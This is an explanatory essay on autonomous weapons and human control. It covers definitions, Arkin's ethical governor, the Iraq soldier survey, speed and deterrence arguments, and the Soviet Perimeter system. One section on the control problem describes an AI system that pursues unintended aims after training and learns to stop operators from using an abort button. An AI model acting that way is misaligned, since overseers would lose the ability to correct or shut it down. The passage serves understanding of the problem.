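# Whether a military AI should be trusted to act without human control

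## What it means for a military machine to act without human control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Since the 1970s, warships have carried radar-guided guns that detect an incoming missile and fire at it faster than a sailor could react. Cameras and recognition software now make it possible to build drones that detect and attack vehicles and people on land. Armed forces also use AI to analyse intelligence and plan operations. People have long disagreed about how far any of these machines should act with nobody in a position to approve or stop them. States have argued over the weapons for more than a decade in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years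 developing an instrument on autonomous weapons but gave no mandate for a binding treaty, as the Turkish broadcaster A News reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The US Department of Defense, in its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target can be a simple matching process. Sensors detect heat, movement, shape or speed, and software compares the readings with a target profile that someone stored in advance. If they match, the weapon attacks. A News stressed in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) that the person who switched the weapon on may therefore not know which object it will hit, or when and where.

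A drone with no pilot on board is not necessarily autonomous, because a person at a screen may be choosing every target. An autonomous weapon does not need AI either, since a ship's gun can work from a short list of conditions that an engineer wrote by hand.

It is harder to say when a person has chosen the target. Someone who sends a weapon against "those four tanks on the ridge" has chosen it, but someone who sends the weapon against "tanks" has not, because the weapon will select which tanks to attack. The US Department of Defense makes the same distinction, counting a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group but not a model of tank. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the Geneva expert group stated much the same distinction for the record in September 2026, shortly before the group adopted its report. He added that the group's description of these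 weapons depends on what a system can do. A drone can therefore fit the description even if its main purpose is something else.

### One attack, three arrangements

Suppose a commander expects enemy troop carriers on a country road and sends a drone with a camera, an explosive charge and software that recognises military vehicles. A farm lorry shaped roughly like a troop carrier then drives down the road.

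With a human in the loop, a person selects each target. For example, a drone's software may flag a lorry and send the picture to an operator, who sees bales of hay and leaves it alone. If the operator then marks a troop carrier, the drone dives at it. The drone can find and track possible targets on its own, time the shot, and steer through the last seconds without a radio link. The Department of Defense still calls such a weapon semi-autonomous because the operator decides what to attack.

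With a human on the loop, a person watches the weapon and can halt it. The drone picks out the lorry, displays its choice and begins its run. It destroys the lorry unless the operator notices the hay in time and calls off the attack, which won't happen if the operator is busy with another screen.

When a human is out of the loop, nobody intervenes after the weapon is activated. For example, a commander sets an area, a time window and a type of target, then launches a drone. The drone attacks a vehicle that matches the target profile, even if it is carrying hay.

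The arrangements differ in what happens when the person does nothing. A drone with a person in the loop does not attack, while one with a person on the loop goes ahead. In the second case, the lorry driver's safety depends on a few seconds of someone's attention and on a working radio. Jamming could end supervision entirely, unless the designers made the drone break off when it loses contact.

The Congressional Research Service, in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, reserves "full autonomy" for weapons with the human out of the loop. The Department of Defense also counts supervised weapons as autonomous, because they need no further input to attack. An official can therefore truthfully report that a person supervises a weapon that the department defines as autonomous. Outlook India (2026) cautions that the loop terms are not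 agreed legal categories, and that the degree of control depends on the design, the deployment and whether an operator can step in before the weapon strikes. Some reported attacks do not fit a single category, including a Russian drone strike in July 2026 in which operators apparently chose the petrol station and software chose the exact target within it.

### Why "judgment" demands less than "control"

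American policy requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person in the loop. The Department of Defense kept that wording from its 2012 directive, and CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, called the phrase a centrepiece of the US position at the United Nations. According to the Congressional Research Service, a person must assess the surroundings and decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The weapon may then operate on its own.

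In the case of the drone with nobody in the loop, the commander has studied the road, believes that the civilians have left, sets a limit of half an hour and orders the launch. That counts as human judgment in the American sense, although nobody will look at the vehicle before the drone strikes it. The human part of the decision can therefore be over before the drone takes off. The department also wants weapons to keep to the time and area the commander intended, and to stop or ask the operator when they cannot. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons.

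Many states and campaigners want a stronger standard, meaningful human control, which requires that people understand, direct and be able to stop each use of force. The commander in the example directed the attack and perhaps understood the weapon well, but nobody could have stopped the attack. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against such weapons, granted that the American wording reflects the value of human judgment, but said that the department had missed a chance to clear up the wording's ambiguity.

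Governments that endorsed the same text also seem to mean rather different things by "control". The Geneva report of September 2026 refers to both control and human judgment, and every state present accepted it. Türkiye did so on the understanding that these terms do not require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. A week later, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia supported human control and wanted each state to decide what form it takes, while Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control.

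In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) ties control to predictability. It supports a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A tank is much more likely to remain a military target than a bus, which may carry soldiers in the morning and civilians by the afternoon. On this view, control comes partly from limiting what the weapon can do before launch, and only partly from a person watching it.

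### Single attacks and strategic decisions

Everything so far concerns single attacks on the battlefield. States also face strategic decisions that may determine the course of a whole war, such as whether a radar signal is a real missile attack, whether to fire interceptors, and whether to launch nuclear weapons. Nuclear command and control usually means the people, sensors, procedures and communications that a state uses to receive warning of a nuclear attack and to order and release its own weapons.

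An argument about single attacks may not apply to nuclear weapons. Battlefield strikes happen in large numbers, so an army could in principle count a machine's errors and compare them with those of soldiers. Nobody has a comparable record of nuclear launch decisions, and a single error could leave no chance to correct it. The machine may also have a different role. A program that reports an incoming attack to a president could do more harm than any drone without firing anything, but it would not be an autonomous weapon by any of the definitions above. The American directive excludes systems that are not weapons, and the Geneva talks concern conventional arms, so neither was intended to cover such a program.

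Missile defence belongs partly to both levels. Shooting down a rocket headed for a base is similar to what the ship's gun does. The target is an object, the time is short, and a person may have no chance to approve each shot. The Department of Defense exempts such supervised defences from its senior review. But if the same interceptor is fired during a standoff between nuclear powers at what turns out to be an airliner, then however the software classified the target, the launch is a strategic event.

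### Rules, classifiers and language models

People use "AI" for machines that work in quite different ways, and much confusion in this debate comes from applying claims about one kind to another.

A system of fixed rules does what its engineers wrote. A ship's gun might fire at anything that approaches above a certain speed, on a certain heading, inside a certain range. An expert can read these conditions and predict how the gun will behave. The weakness is that the engineers may not foresee every case, so the gun would fire at a friendly aircraft that happened to meet every condition.

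Engineers make a learned classifier by feeding a program many labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers until its labels mostly agree with theirs, instead of writing the conditions themselves. The classifier can then score new pictures, and may pick out a tank half hidden under a tree, which hand-written rules would probably miss. Its mistakes are harder to foresee because they depend on how the new scene differs from the training pictures, and snow or a tarpaulin may be enough to cause one.

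General-purpose language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, learn to predict what comes next from enormous amounts of text, and developers then train them further to follow instructions. These models can discuss the rules of engagement, summarise reports or draft a plan, none of which a tank classifier can do. They can also change their answer when someone rewords the question, or give a fluent answer that is false. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, he said that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for them. His claim was about models like Claude and has little bearing on the ship's gun. Fifty years of experience with guns on ships is also weak evidence that a language model would give sound advice in a nuclear crisis. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of April 2026 the Pentagon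 was not publicly known to have put any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

### What "logical" can mean

The case for trusting machines often begins from the thought that a machine is logical and a frightened soldier is not. People mean at least four things by this:

- the machine follows rules, such as "never attack an ambulance";
- it is consistent, so that it treats like cases alike every time;
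- it maximises a stated goal, choosing whatever action scores best;
- it has no emotions, and so no panic and no wish for revenge.

A machine can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a checkpoint gun that fired at a passing vehicle whenever a random number generator produced a six would have no emotions. But it would also treat identical vehicles differently, pursue no goal, and obey no rule about what it may attack.

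If the random numbers are replaced with a classifier that misidentifies every ambulance that has a roof rack as a rocket launcher, the gun becomes consistent, but it breaks the rule about ambulances whenever one of these arrives. Consistency is worth having only if the repeated decision is a good one. An army that installs the same software at a thousand checkpoints will have the same error at all of them.

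If an autonomous gun has the goal of destroying as many enemy vehicles as possible, and harm to bystanders doesn't affect its score, then its best available move is to fire at a troop carrier parked beside a school. A rule against firing near schools would forbid that shot. Maximising a goal conflicts with following rules whenever the goal leaves out something the rules protect.

Language models can produce the reply an angry person would give, whether or not they feel anything, because they learn from human writing, a great deal of which was written in fear and anger. Someone who wants a machine because it will not panic should therefore ask how it behaves under pressure, rather than assume that a machine without feelings will stay calm.

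Following the law is also difficult for a machine because an engineer could write down only part of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, as rules. "Do not attack ambulances" is fairly precise, but the duty to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians requires weighing that harm against the military gain, and the law sets no number at which the harm becomes too great.

### Trust, warranted trust and the control problem

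Warranted trust in a machine is reliance that matches how reliable the machine is in the conditions where it is used. A crew that has watched its drone identify fifty vehicles correctly on a summer training range will probably rely on it. If the same crew is then sent to a snowbound town, where the software does far worse, they may trust it as much as before, even though they no longer have good reason to. People can also trust a system too little, as when a crew ignores a good warning system because of one notorious failure. A survey of soldiers or voters can therefore show how much they trust such machines, but not how much they should.

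Besides the worry about reliability at a fixed task, there is the control problem, which is how to ensure that a capable AI system pursues what its operators intend and remains correctable when it does not. Developers train such systems by rewarding behaviour they can measure, and a system may behave well in training while pursuing an aim that differs from theirs in new circumstances. They also want corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction or shutdown. The problem barely arises for a gun with six written conditions, but it grows as systems become more general and better at planning. "Control" here means control over what the system is trying to do, whereas in the Geneva talks it means a person's control over an attack. An operator could have a working abort button and still face the control problem if the system has learned to act in ways that keep the operator from pressing it.

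There are five main positions on whether a military AI should act without human control. Some people hold that machines would decide better than soldiers because they would apply the rules without fear or anger. Others argue that attacks now come too fast for people to handle, and that a state that waits for human approval will lose to a rival that does not. Opponents of both views hold that killing must remain a human decision even if machines make fewer mistakes. People concerned with the control problem object that nobody yet knows how to keep a very capable system to its intended purpose. Still others think the answer depends on the task, and would trust a machine to shoot down a missile, for instance, but not to choose a human target or launch a nuclear weapon.

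## The case that machines would decide better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the best-known argument for this view. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) argues that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people, even after training, to keep to the law of war amid the horror of a battlefield. A robot would lack the fear, anger and survival instinct that lead soldiers to break the law, so it could break the law less often, and fewer civilians would die. In *Counterpoint* (2015), Arkin wrote that he opposes killing in all its forms and hopes nobody will ever need these machines. But he expects wars to continue, and he considers the present number of civilian deaths unacceptable.

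### Why a robot could afford to wait

When a car speeds towards a checkpoint and ignores the signals to stop, the driver may be a suicide bomber or may be rushing a sick child to hospital. A soldier who waits to find out will die if the car holds a bomb, so he has a strong reason to fire early. A robot could let the car drive up to the barrier, and if the car exploded the army would lose a machine. The first advantage Arkin lists for robots is that they need not protect themselves when they are unsure of a target. A commander can therefore make a robot take risks for civilians that few people would take, even if it sees no better than a soldier.

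Soldiers also kill out of anger. According to Arkin, the usual explanations for war crimes include a wish for revenge after heavy losses, frustration, contempt for the enemy and pleasure in the power to kill. Engineers have no reason to build these motives into the kind of robot Arkin has in mind, which follows written rules.

People under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect, which Arkin calls "scenario fulfillment". He cites it as one likely reason the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A program need not have this failing. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors than people, such as radar that penetrates walls, and to combine reports from many distant sources before firing, faster than any person could.

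Finally, a robot that works beside soldiers could record what everyone does and report violations. Arkin suggests that soldiers might behave better merely because it is there. They might also resent it, and he lists the effect on squad cohesion among the objections to his proposal.

### What American troops in Iraq told the Army

Arkin's main evidence about modern soldiers is a survey that the US Army carried out in Iraq between August and October 2006. A team led by Colonel Carl Castro, a psychiatry researcher, collected anonymous answers from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to the Army news release *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007). The survey was the Army's fourth study of the mental health of troops in Iraq and the first to ask about the treatment of civilians.

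About 10% said that they had mistreated non-combatants, by needlessly damaging their property or by hitting or kicking them. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or obtain important information. Just under 10% said that their unit modified the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may or must use force, to get the mission done. Arkin also reproduces these answers:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
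|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels. This supports Arkin's claim that emotion causes some of this mistreatment.

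HuffPost reported that officials said they chose the units with the most exposure to combat for the survey, so the figures probably overstate misconduct among American troops in general. On the other hand, some people will not admit to kicking a civilian even on an anonymous form. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that troops who had such thoughts did not act on them, which is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who said they had mistreated somebody.

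The figures on reporting a killing also need careful reading. The 45% and 60% of troops who "did not agree" that they would report a comrade include any who were undecided, but *Warfare* (2026), a recent discussion of autonomous weapons, describes them all as troops who would not report one. A later paper by Army doctors, *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011), found that 44% of the soldiers surveyed in 2006 would report such a killing, compared with the 55% implied by Arkin's figure. The lower figure supports Arkin's argument because it makes the soldiers look worse.

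A bigger limitation is that the five kinds of misconduct Warner and colleagues list from the survey do not include killing. The list covers insults, damage to property, hitting or kicking, and modifying or ignoring the rules of engagement. The survey gives good reason to think that anger and heavy combat make soldiers treat civilians worse, but it does not measure how often soldiers kill unlawfully, which is the rate an armed robot would have to beat.

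### Fewer violations than soldiers commit

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin's baseline is that robots must follow international humanitarian law better than humans do and perform the mission at least as well. He does not expect them to behave perfectly. He thinks robots can eventually meet this baseline, "but not soon and not easily", and without all the moral faculties of a person.

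For example, suppose soldiers commit ten violations in every thousand engagements on a certain kind of mission, and robots commit six. The robots pass Arkin's test even though they still commit violations. If armies refused to use them, four more violations would occur in every thousand engagements. This is why Arkin thinks there may even be a moral imperative to use such robots once they exist. By his account, Human Rights Watch saw a similar imperative to use precision-guided munitions in cities, and he finds its call for a ban on autonomous weapons inconsistent with that. But a guided bomb usually hits a target that a person has chosen, so someone can consistently support guided bombs and object to machines choosing the targets.

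Arkin supports a moratorium on deploying these weapons until they meet international standards. He opposes a ban before anyone has done the research, but says he would not oppose one if the goal proved unachievable.

### How the ethical governor works

Arkin and his colleagues built a prototype of the software that such a robot would need and tested it in simulation. They called its central part an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapons that would carry it out, and can block the attack. Just Security's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, a synopsis of Arkin's 2009 book, describes four components, including the governor.

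The governor works with two kinds of written rule. Prohibitions, such as the rule against attacking hospitals, come mainly from the law of war. They carry over between missions, and changing them takes special permission under a two-key system. Obligations come from the rules of engagement and specify what the robot must attack on each mission. The rules of engagement can also add prohibitions, such as a ban on firing outside a marked zone. Arkin told Robohub that a logic of prohibitions, obligations and permissions is more transparent than some alternatives. An investigator could look up which rule blocked an attack, which is not possible with a soldier's instinct.

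An attack has to pass through these steps:

1. People authorise the robot to use lethal force and take responsibility for it.
2. Recognition software labels a possible target and gives a certainty for the label. If the certainty is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot holds its fire, though it may move to get a better look.
3. The governor turns the sensor readings, maps and mission orders into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
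4. It checks these statements against every active prohibition. If even one prohibition applies, it blocks the attack and reports the reason.
5. It then checks the obligations. If none applies, it blocks the attack, even though no rule forbids it.
6. If the attack is still possible, the governor estimates the harm to civilians from different weapons and release points. It discards any option that would break a prohibition and looks for the least harmful of the rest. If that option would still do too much harm for the importance of the target, it tries a less powerful weapon. If no weapon will do, the robot does not attack.

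Under Arkin's design, a robot may use force only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. A soldier who sees nothing wrong with a shot may well take it, but the robot would not fire unless its orders required the attack. The design also includes a "responsibility advisor" with what Communications of the ACM calls a negative override, which lets a person stop the robot.

### A convoy between a hospital and a taxi

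In one of the simulations, a drone with missiles and 500-pound bombs finds an enemy convoy on a road. A hospital is to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The control software proposes an attack.

The drone has identified the convoy with enough certainty, and the convoy is inside a zone where the drone may attack. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy as such, and the drone's orders oblige it to engage enemy convoys. The governor therefore estimates the harm next.

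The designers gave each target a score for military importance from one to five. The governor allows no harm to civilians at a score of one, low harm at two, medium harm at three or four, and high harm at five. Targets in this area score two. The governor starts with the bomb, which has a 90% chance of destroying the convoy, compared with 20% for a missile. It discards release points that would damage the hospital, which is prohibited, and those that would damage the apartment building, because too many people would die. It then finds a point that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. The governor allows this, and the drone drops the bomb.

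Arkin's team invented these numbers for the demonstration, and the result depends on them. If they had scored the convoy at one instead of two, the governor would have had to find an option that also spared the taxi or block the attack. The law of war contains no such scale, and Arkin's critics strongly question whether engineers can turn a legal judgment into one.

In another simulation, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocks the attack because the rules protect cultural property, and the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. That rule doesn't cover funerals, so if the soldiers had been burying their comrade in an open field, stopping the attack would have required a different rule that somebody had thought of beforehand.

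### Bounded morality

Arkin would keep robots out of most situations that nobody foresaw. He uses the term "bounded morality" for a system's adherence to moral standards only in the situations its designers built it for. His examples are clearing rooms, fighting snipers and guarding the edge of a demilitarised zone. He would use robots in intense wars between states but not in counterinsurgencies, where they would meet more civilians. They would work alongside soldiers and never replace them. People would be able to override the robots while they operate, an arrangement known in this debate as having a human on the loop.

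Narrowing the mission makes the task much easier. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to cross a demilitarised zone at night, so a robot there needs little information about how civilians behave. Room clearing is a less convincing example, because a family may be hiding in the room.

The limit also weakens the link between Arkin's evidence and his remedy. The Iraq survey came from a counterinsurgency, in which soldiers met civilians every day and often could not tell who the enemy was. Arkin would not use robots in that kind of war, and he accepts that they are no short-term answer to it. A robot in a demilitarised zone would not protect an Iraqi family from an angry patrol. Arkin can therefore claim a much smaller benefit in the near future than the survey might suggest.

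### The American case at the United Nations

The US government made a more practical case in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the Geneva talks. It described five ways in which autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians:

- Munitions can destroy or disable themselves. Some anti-aircraft shells that miss already do so, which lowers the risk that they cause damage when they fall to the ground.
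- Software can search hours of drone video and alert commanders to civilians they would otherwise have missed.
- Computer models can predict the effects of a strike, so that planners can choose a safer weapon or angle.
- Weapons that find and track targets themselves can hit more accurately and carry smaller warheads.
- Robots and automatic defences can reduce the need to return fire at once. For example, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets gives a commander time to work out who fired them.

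The paper's best evidence is about accuracy. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge over seven years, until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Fewer bombs generally mean fewer stray bombs. But people had chosen the bridge as the target, so the example doesn't show whether a machine would choose targets well. The Sensor-Fuzed Weapon is closer to the kind of machine in dispute, because it scatters small munitions that use their own sensors to detect and attack tanks and armoured vehicles.

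The United States concluded that governments should encourage such innovation instead of stigmatising or banning it, and it repeated the five benefits in a statement to the talks, *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020). Unlike Arkin, it did not claim that machines could be more ethical than soldiers. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the United States said the key issue was making sure that machines help carry out what commanders and operators intend. On this view, the machine helps people carry out their decisions better, so its greater precision would not protect the victims of a commander who intended something unlawful.

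More recent versions of the case make similar arguments. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, sets out a consequentialist case, which judges weapons by the harm they cause. On this view, people's emotional decisions cause civilian casualties, and well-programmed systems could apply the law more consistently. If autonomous weapons would kill fewer innocent people, the argument goes, then restricting them is itself ethically doubtful. *Warfare* repeats Arkin's point about reporting violations and suggests that machines might be more transparent than soldiers about their decisions. It also responds to the worry that nobody could answer for a machine's crimes, arguing that a person decided to use the weapon and may be a better candidate for blame than the weapon.

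But total harm depends on how often countries fight and how often their weapons fire, as well as on the violations in each engagement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also reports studies suggesting that countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can send autonomous systems instead of troops. Robots could then break the law less often than soldiers in every battle and still cause more deaths overall, because there would be more battles. They might also fire more often, since a robot required to attack would not hold back as many soldiers do. Arkin himself cites a study of 400 American soldiers in the Second World War, in which only 15% had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the chance.

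### The governor must know who is a civilian

The governor applies its rules to labels produced by sensors and recognition software. Suppose the threshold is 95% certainty, and the software classifies a farmer carrying a hoe, with 98% certainty, as a fighter carrying a rifle. The rule against attacking civilians doesn't apply, because the farmer isn't labeled a civilian. Even if every later step is logically correct, the farmer still dies. A clinic that opened last week could be attacked in the same way if nobody has put it on the map.

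In 2010 Arkin listed software that can distinguish combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems" that remained. In 2013 he added the difficulty of recognising people who are out of the fight because of wounds or surrender. The governor treats a soldier who surrenders as a non-combatant and signals friendly forces to take him prisoner. But the software must first recognise that he is surrendering, which may be harder if he is half hidden behind a wall.

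One of the defenders' replies is that recognition will improve. CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) argues that it makes little sense to ban weapons because of the state of technology today, and points to the sensors that can let self-driving cars avoid pedestrians. Arkin likewise sees no fundamental scientific barrier. This is a good reply to a permanent ban that rests only on poor recognition, but it gives no reason to trust a particular weapon now, and Arkin does not claim that it does. A car also has an easier task in one respect, because it has to avoid everyone and does not need to know whose side a pedestrian is on.

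Another reply is that a robot can hold its fire when in doubt. If firing at 95% certainty is too risky, its operators can raise the threshold to 99%, though more real fighters will then escape. An army can accept that more easily when it isn't risking a soldier's life. But a higher threshold protects civilians only if the certainty figures are accurate. Of the people the software labels as fighters with 98% certainty, about 98 in 100 must be fighters. That may not hold in an unfamiliar town, where the farmer with the hoe could score 99.5%. How well anyone can measure this accuracy before a war is a separate problem.

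Defenders can also rightly say that soldiers mistake hoes for rifles. Under Arkin's standard, all that matters is which of the two makes fewer unlawful attacks. To find out, someone would have to compare soldiers and machines on the same kind of mission in similar conditions. The Iraq survey did not measure how often soldiers misidentify people, and a simulation with invented numbers cannot show how often a robot would.

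### A soldier alone, or a soldier with a machine

Arkin mostly compares a robot with an unaided soldier, but many of the robot's advantages don't depend on letting it decide. At the checkpoint, a soldier operating the robot remotely from a safe room could let the car reach the barrier, since he would not die if it exploded. According to the American paper, remotely piloted aircraft and ground robots let troops keep their distance and be patient. Soldiers can also use through-wall radar and software that combines reports, and an unarmed camera can record a war crime. Two of the paper's five benefits, greater awareness of civilians and better predictions of a strike's effects, are described as aids to human commanders.

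An army could even install the governor between a soldier's trigger and the weapon, where it would block a shot at a hospital but never start an attack. Arkin came close to this idea in 2015, when he welcomed ethical advisory systems that would help soldiers make decisions.

A machine that wrongly attacks fewer civilians than a soldier would may still attack more than the two would if both had to approve. Suppose, for illustration, that a soldier would wrongly approve an attack on 4 of every 100 civilians he sees, and a machine on 2 of every 100. If an attack needs the approval of both, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about fewer than 1 civilian in 1,000. The pair is far safer for civilians than the machine alone, though it will also miss more real targets. The gain depends on the soldier forming his own view. If he approves whatever the machine recommends, the pair will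 be wrong about 2 of every 100 civilians, the same as the machine alone.

Soldiers can also improve without help from machines. In late 2007 and early 2008, an American division in Iraq gave its troops ethics training that took no more than 90 minutes. Officers showed clips from war films such as *Platoon* and led discussions of them. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers from one brigade, surveyed before the training, with 421 surveyed about three months after it. The share who reported needlessly damaging or destroying private property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

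The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the improvement may simply reflect quieter months after the training. Some soldiers may also have learned which answers their officers wanted. And the intensity of combat remained the strongest predictor of misconduct, as Arkin would expect. Still, these are large changes for an hour and a half of training, and make his pessimism about reforming soldiers look premature. An army that wants fewer violations should compare an autonomous robot with a trained, well-equipped soldier rather than with the angriest soldiers of 2006.

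Arkin responds that remote control probably doesn't make people more humane. Distance can numb an operator to the fact that he is killing someone, and abuses with Predator and Reaper drones have happened with a human operator directly in charge. He adds that a soldier who can overrule the machine may do so when it is right, for instance by firing a shot that the governor had blocked. An army could prevent such shots by letting soldiers cancel the machine's attacks but not override its refusals.

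Arkin also replies that battle already moves too fast for soldiers to make sound decisions. A second opinion takes a few seconds, and a crew will not have them in some attacks. The soldier and the machine cannot then decide together, so the army must either let the machine act alone or accept the hit.

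## The case from speed, deterrence and rivals

A state may want a machine to act alone, even if it believes a person would judge better, because it thinks waiting for human approval would do more harm than the machine's mistakes. An attack can arrive before anyone has time to approve a response. An enemy may hope to escape retaliation by killing or frightening the people who would order it. A state that insists on human approval may also fear losing to a rival that does not.

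### Minutes for leaders, seconds for interceptors

In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut the time to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15, as Lowther and McGiffin recount in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019). They quote an engineer at RAND, an American research institute, who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Hypersonic glide vehicles can fly at nearly 20 times the speed of sound and turn in flight, so the defender may not learn their target until the last few seconds.

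Leaders have only part of a missile's flight time to decide how to respond, because sensors must first detect the launch and any order must then reach the missile crews. FAS's *Strategic Command and Control* describes an alert during Boris Yeltsin's presidency, when a rocket launch activated the nuclear briefcases of Yeltsin, his defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They watched the rocket's flight on their terminals and held an emergency conference. The alert ended after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline for deciding.

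Missile defence can leave even less time. In a podcast in March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, discussed Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump plans to build partly in space. He described a hypothetical case in which the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he said that human operators might not be able to tell by eye what they were shooting at. He considered an autonomous response low risk because it would happen in space, against something that was "trying to get you". He also told Pirate Wires, an online magazine, that it was impractical to station people in orbit to aim the interceptors. AI might instead distinguish a warhead from a decoy and choose which weapon to fire.

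Suppose sensors take 20 seconds to track the missile and an interceptor needs 50 seconds to reach it. An operator then has 20 seconds to look at a screen, understand it and answer. If 30 objects arrive together, some of them decoys, he has less than a second for each, so in practice he can only approve everything or nothing. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, concluded that machines must run Golden Dome's whole command system without human input, Sherman reported in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (2025).

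This argument is strong in the case of interception. A mistaken shot usually wastes an interceptor, while a missed shot may lead to the loss of a city. People can also make the important choices beforehand, such as when to switch the system on and what it may fire at. Michael's other example, a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers, is much like the guns that warships have carried for decades.

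His point about space is weaker. An interceptor that fired early in a missile's flight would have only seconds to distinguish an attack from a missile test or a satellite launch. Destroying a Chinese satellite rocket by mistake might start a crisis even if nobody died.

### Drones that lose their radio link

An operator cannot approve an attack if the enemy has jammed the radio. If drones turn back whenever they lose contact, an enemy with enough jammers can defeat the whole fleet. Some armies control drones through long cables instead, but the cables limit where the drones can go. Schwartz and Horowitz note in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that greater autonomy makes drones less vulnerable to jamming without the drawbacks of a cable. The two political scientists, one of them a former Pentagon official, also expect armies to buy millions of drones, too many to manage well without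 AI.

But jamming often interrupts only the end of an attack, when a semi-autonomous drone can finish its run on a target that an operator has already marked. A drone needs to choose its own targets only when it must search where no signal can reach it, for example to find mobile missile launchers far behind the front. In that case, an army must either use an autonomous weapon or give up the mission.

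### Why retaliation can wait

Lowther and McGiffin apply the speed argument to nuclear retaliation. They say that a president may have at most six minutes to decide, and that new missiles could soon make it impossible to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order in time.

An interceptor must fire in time to hit the incoming missile, but a submarine can retaliate a day later and still destroy the same cities. Retaliation has a deadline because an attack might destroy the missiles in their silos, the leaders, or the communications between leaders and missiles. A state can therefore gain time by making these harder to destroy. Lowther and McGiffin recognise that the United States could, for instance, put missiles on roads and railways and prepare to absorb a first strike before deciding how to respond. They object that this would mean accepting the deaths of many Americans in that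 strike. But faster retaliation would not stop the missiles already on their way, so it could save those people only by deterring the attack.

### Why a state might want retaliation to be automatic

Deterrence works when an attacker expects the response to do it more harm than the attack is worth. An attacker could try to prevent a response through decapitation, which means killing the leaders who can order a launch before they give the order. It might also hope that any surviving leader would hold back, because destroying the enemy's cities after deterrence has failed brings nobody back to life and invites another strike. A threat to retaliate is even harder to believe when a state makes it to defend an ally. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, doubted that the United States would sacrifice New York to protect Paris.

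A machine that launches automatically removes both hopes. Killing the president does not disable it, and it has no fear of what comes next.

The Soviet Union built a system of roughly this kind, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, which entered service in the 1980s. It worked in these steps:

1. In a crisis, a senior official switched it on.
2. It monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
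3. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link was dead, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

That official could then send up rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Former Soviet officials have disagreed about whether the system could also launch without human approval, but more recent accounts describe it as semi-automatic. If those accounts are right, Perimeter automated the transfer of authority but left the launch decision to a person. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, stressed that a single man with a launch button would make that decision.

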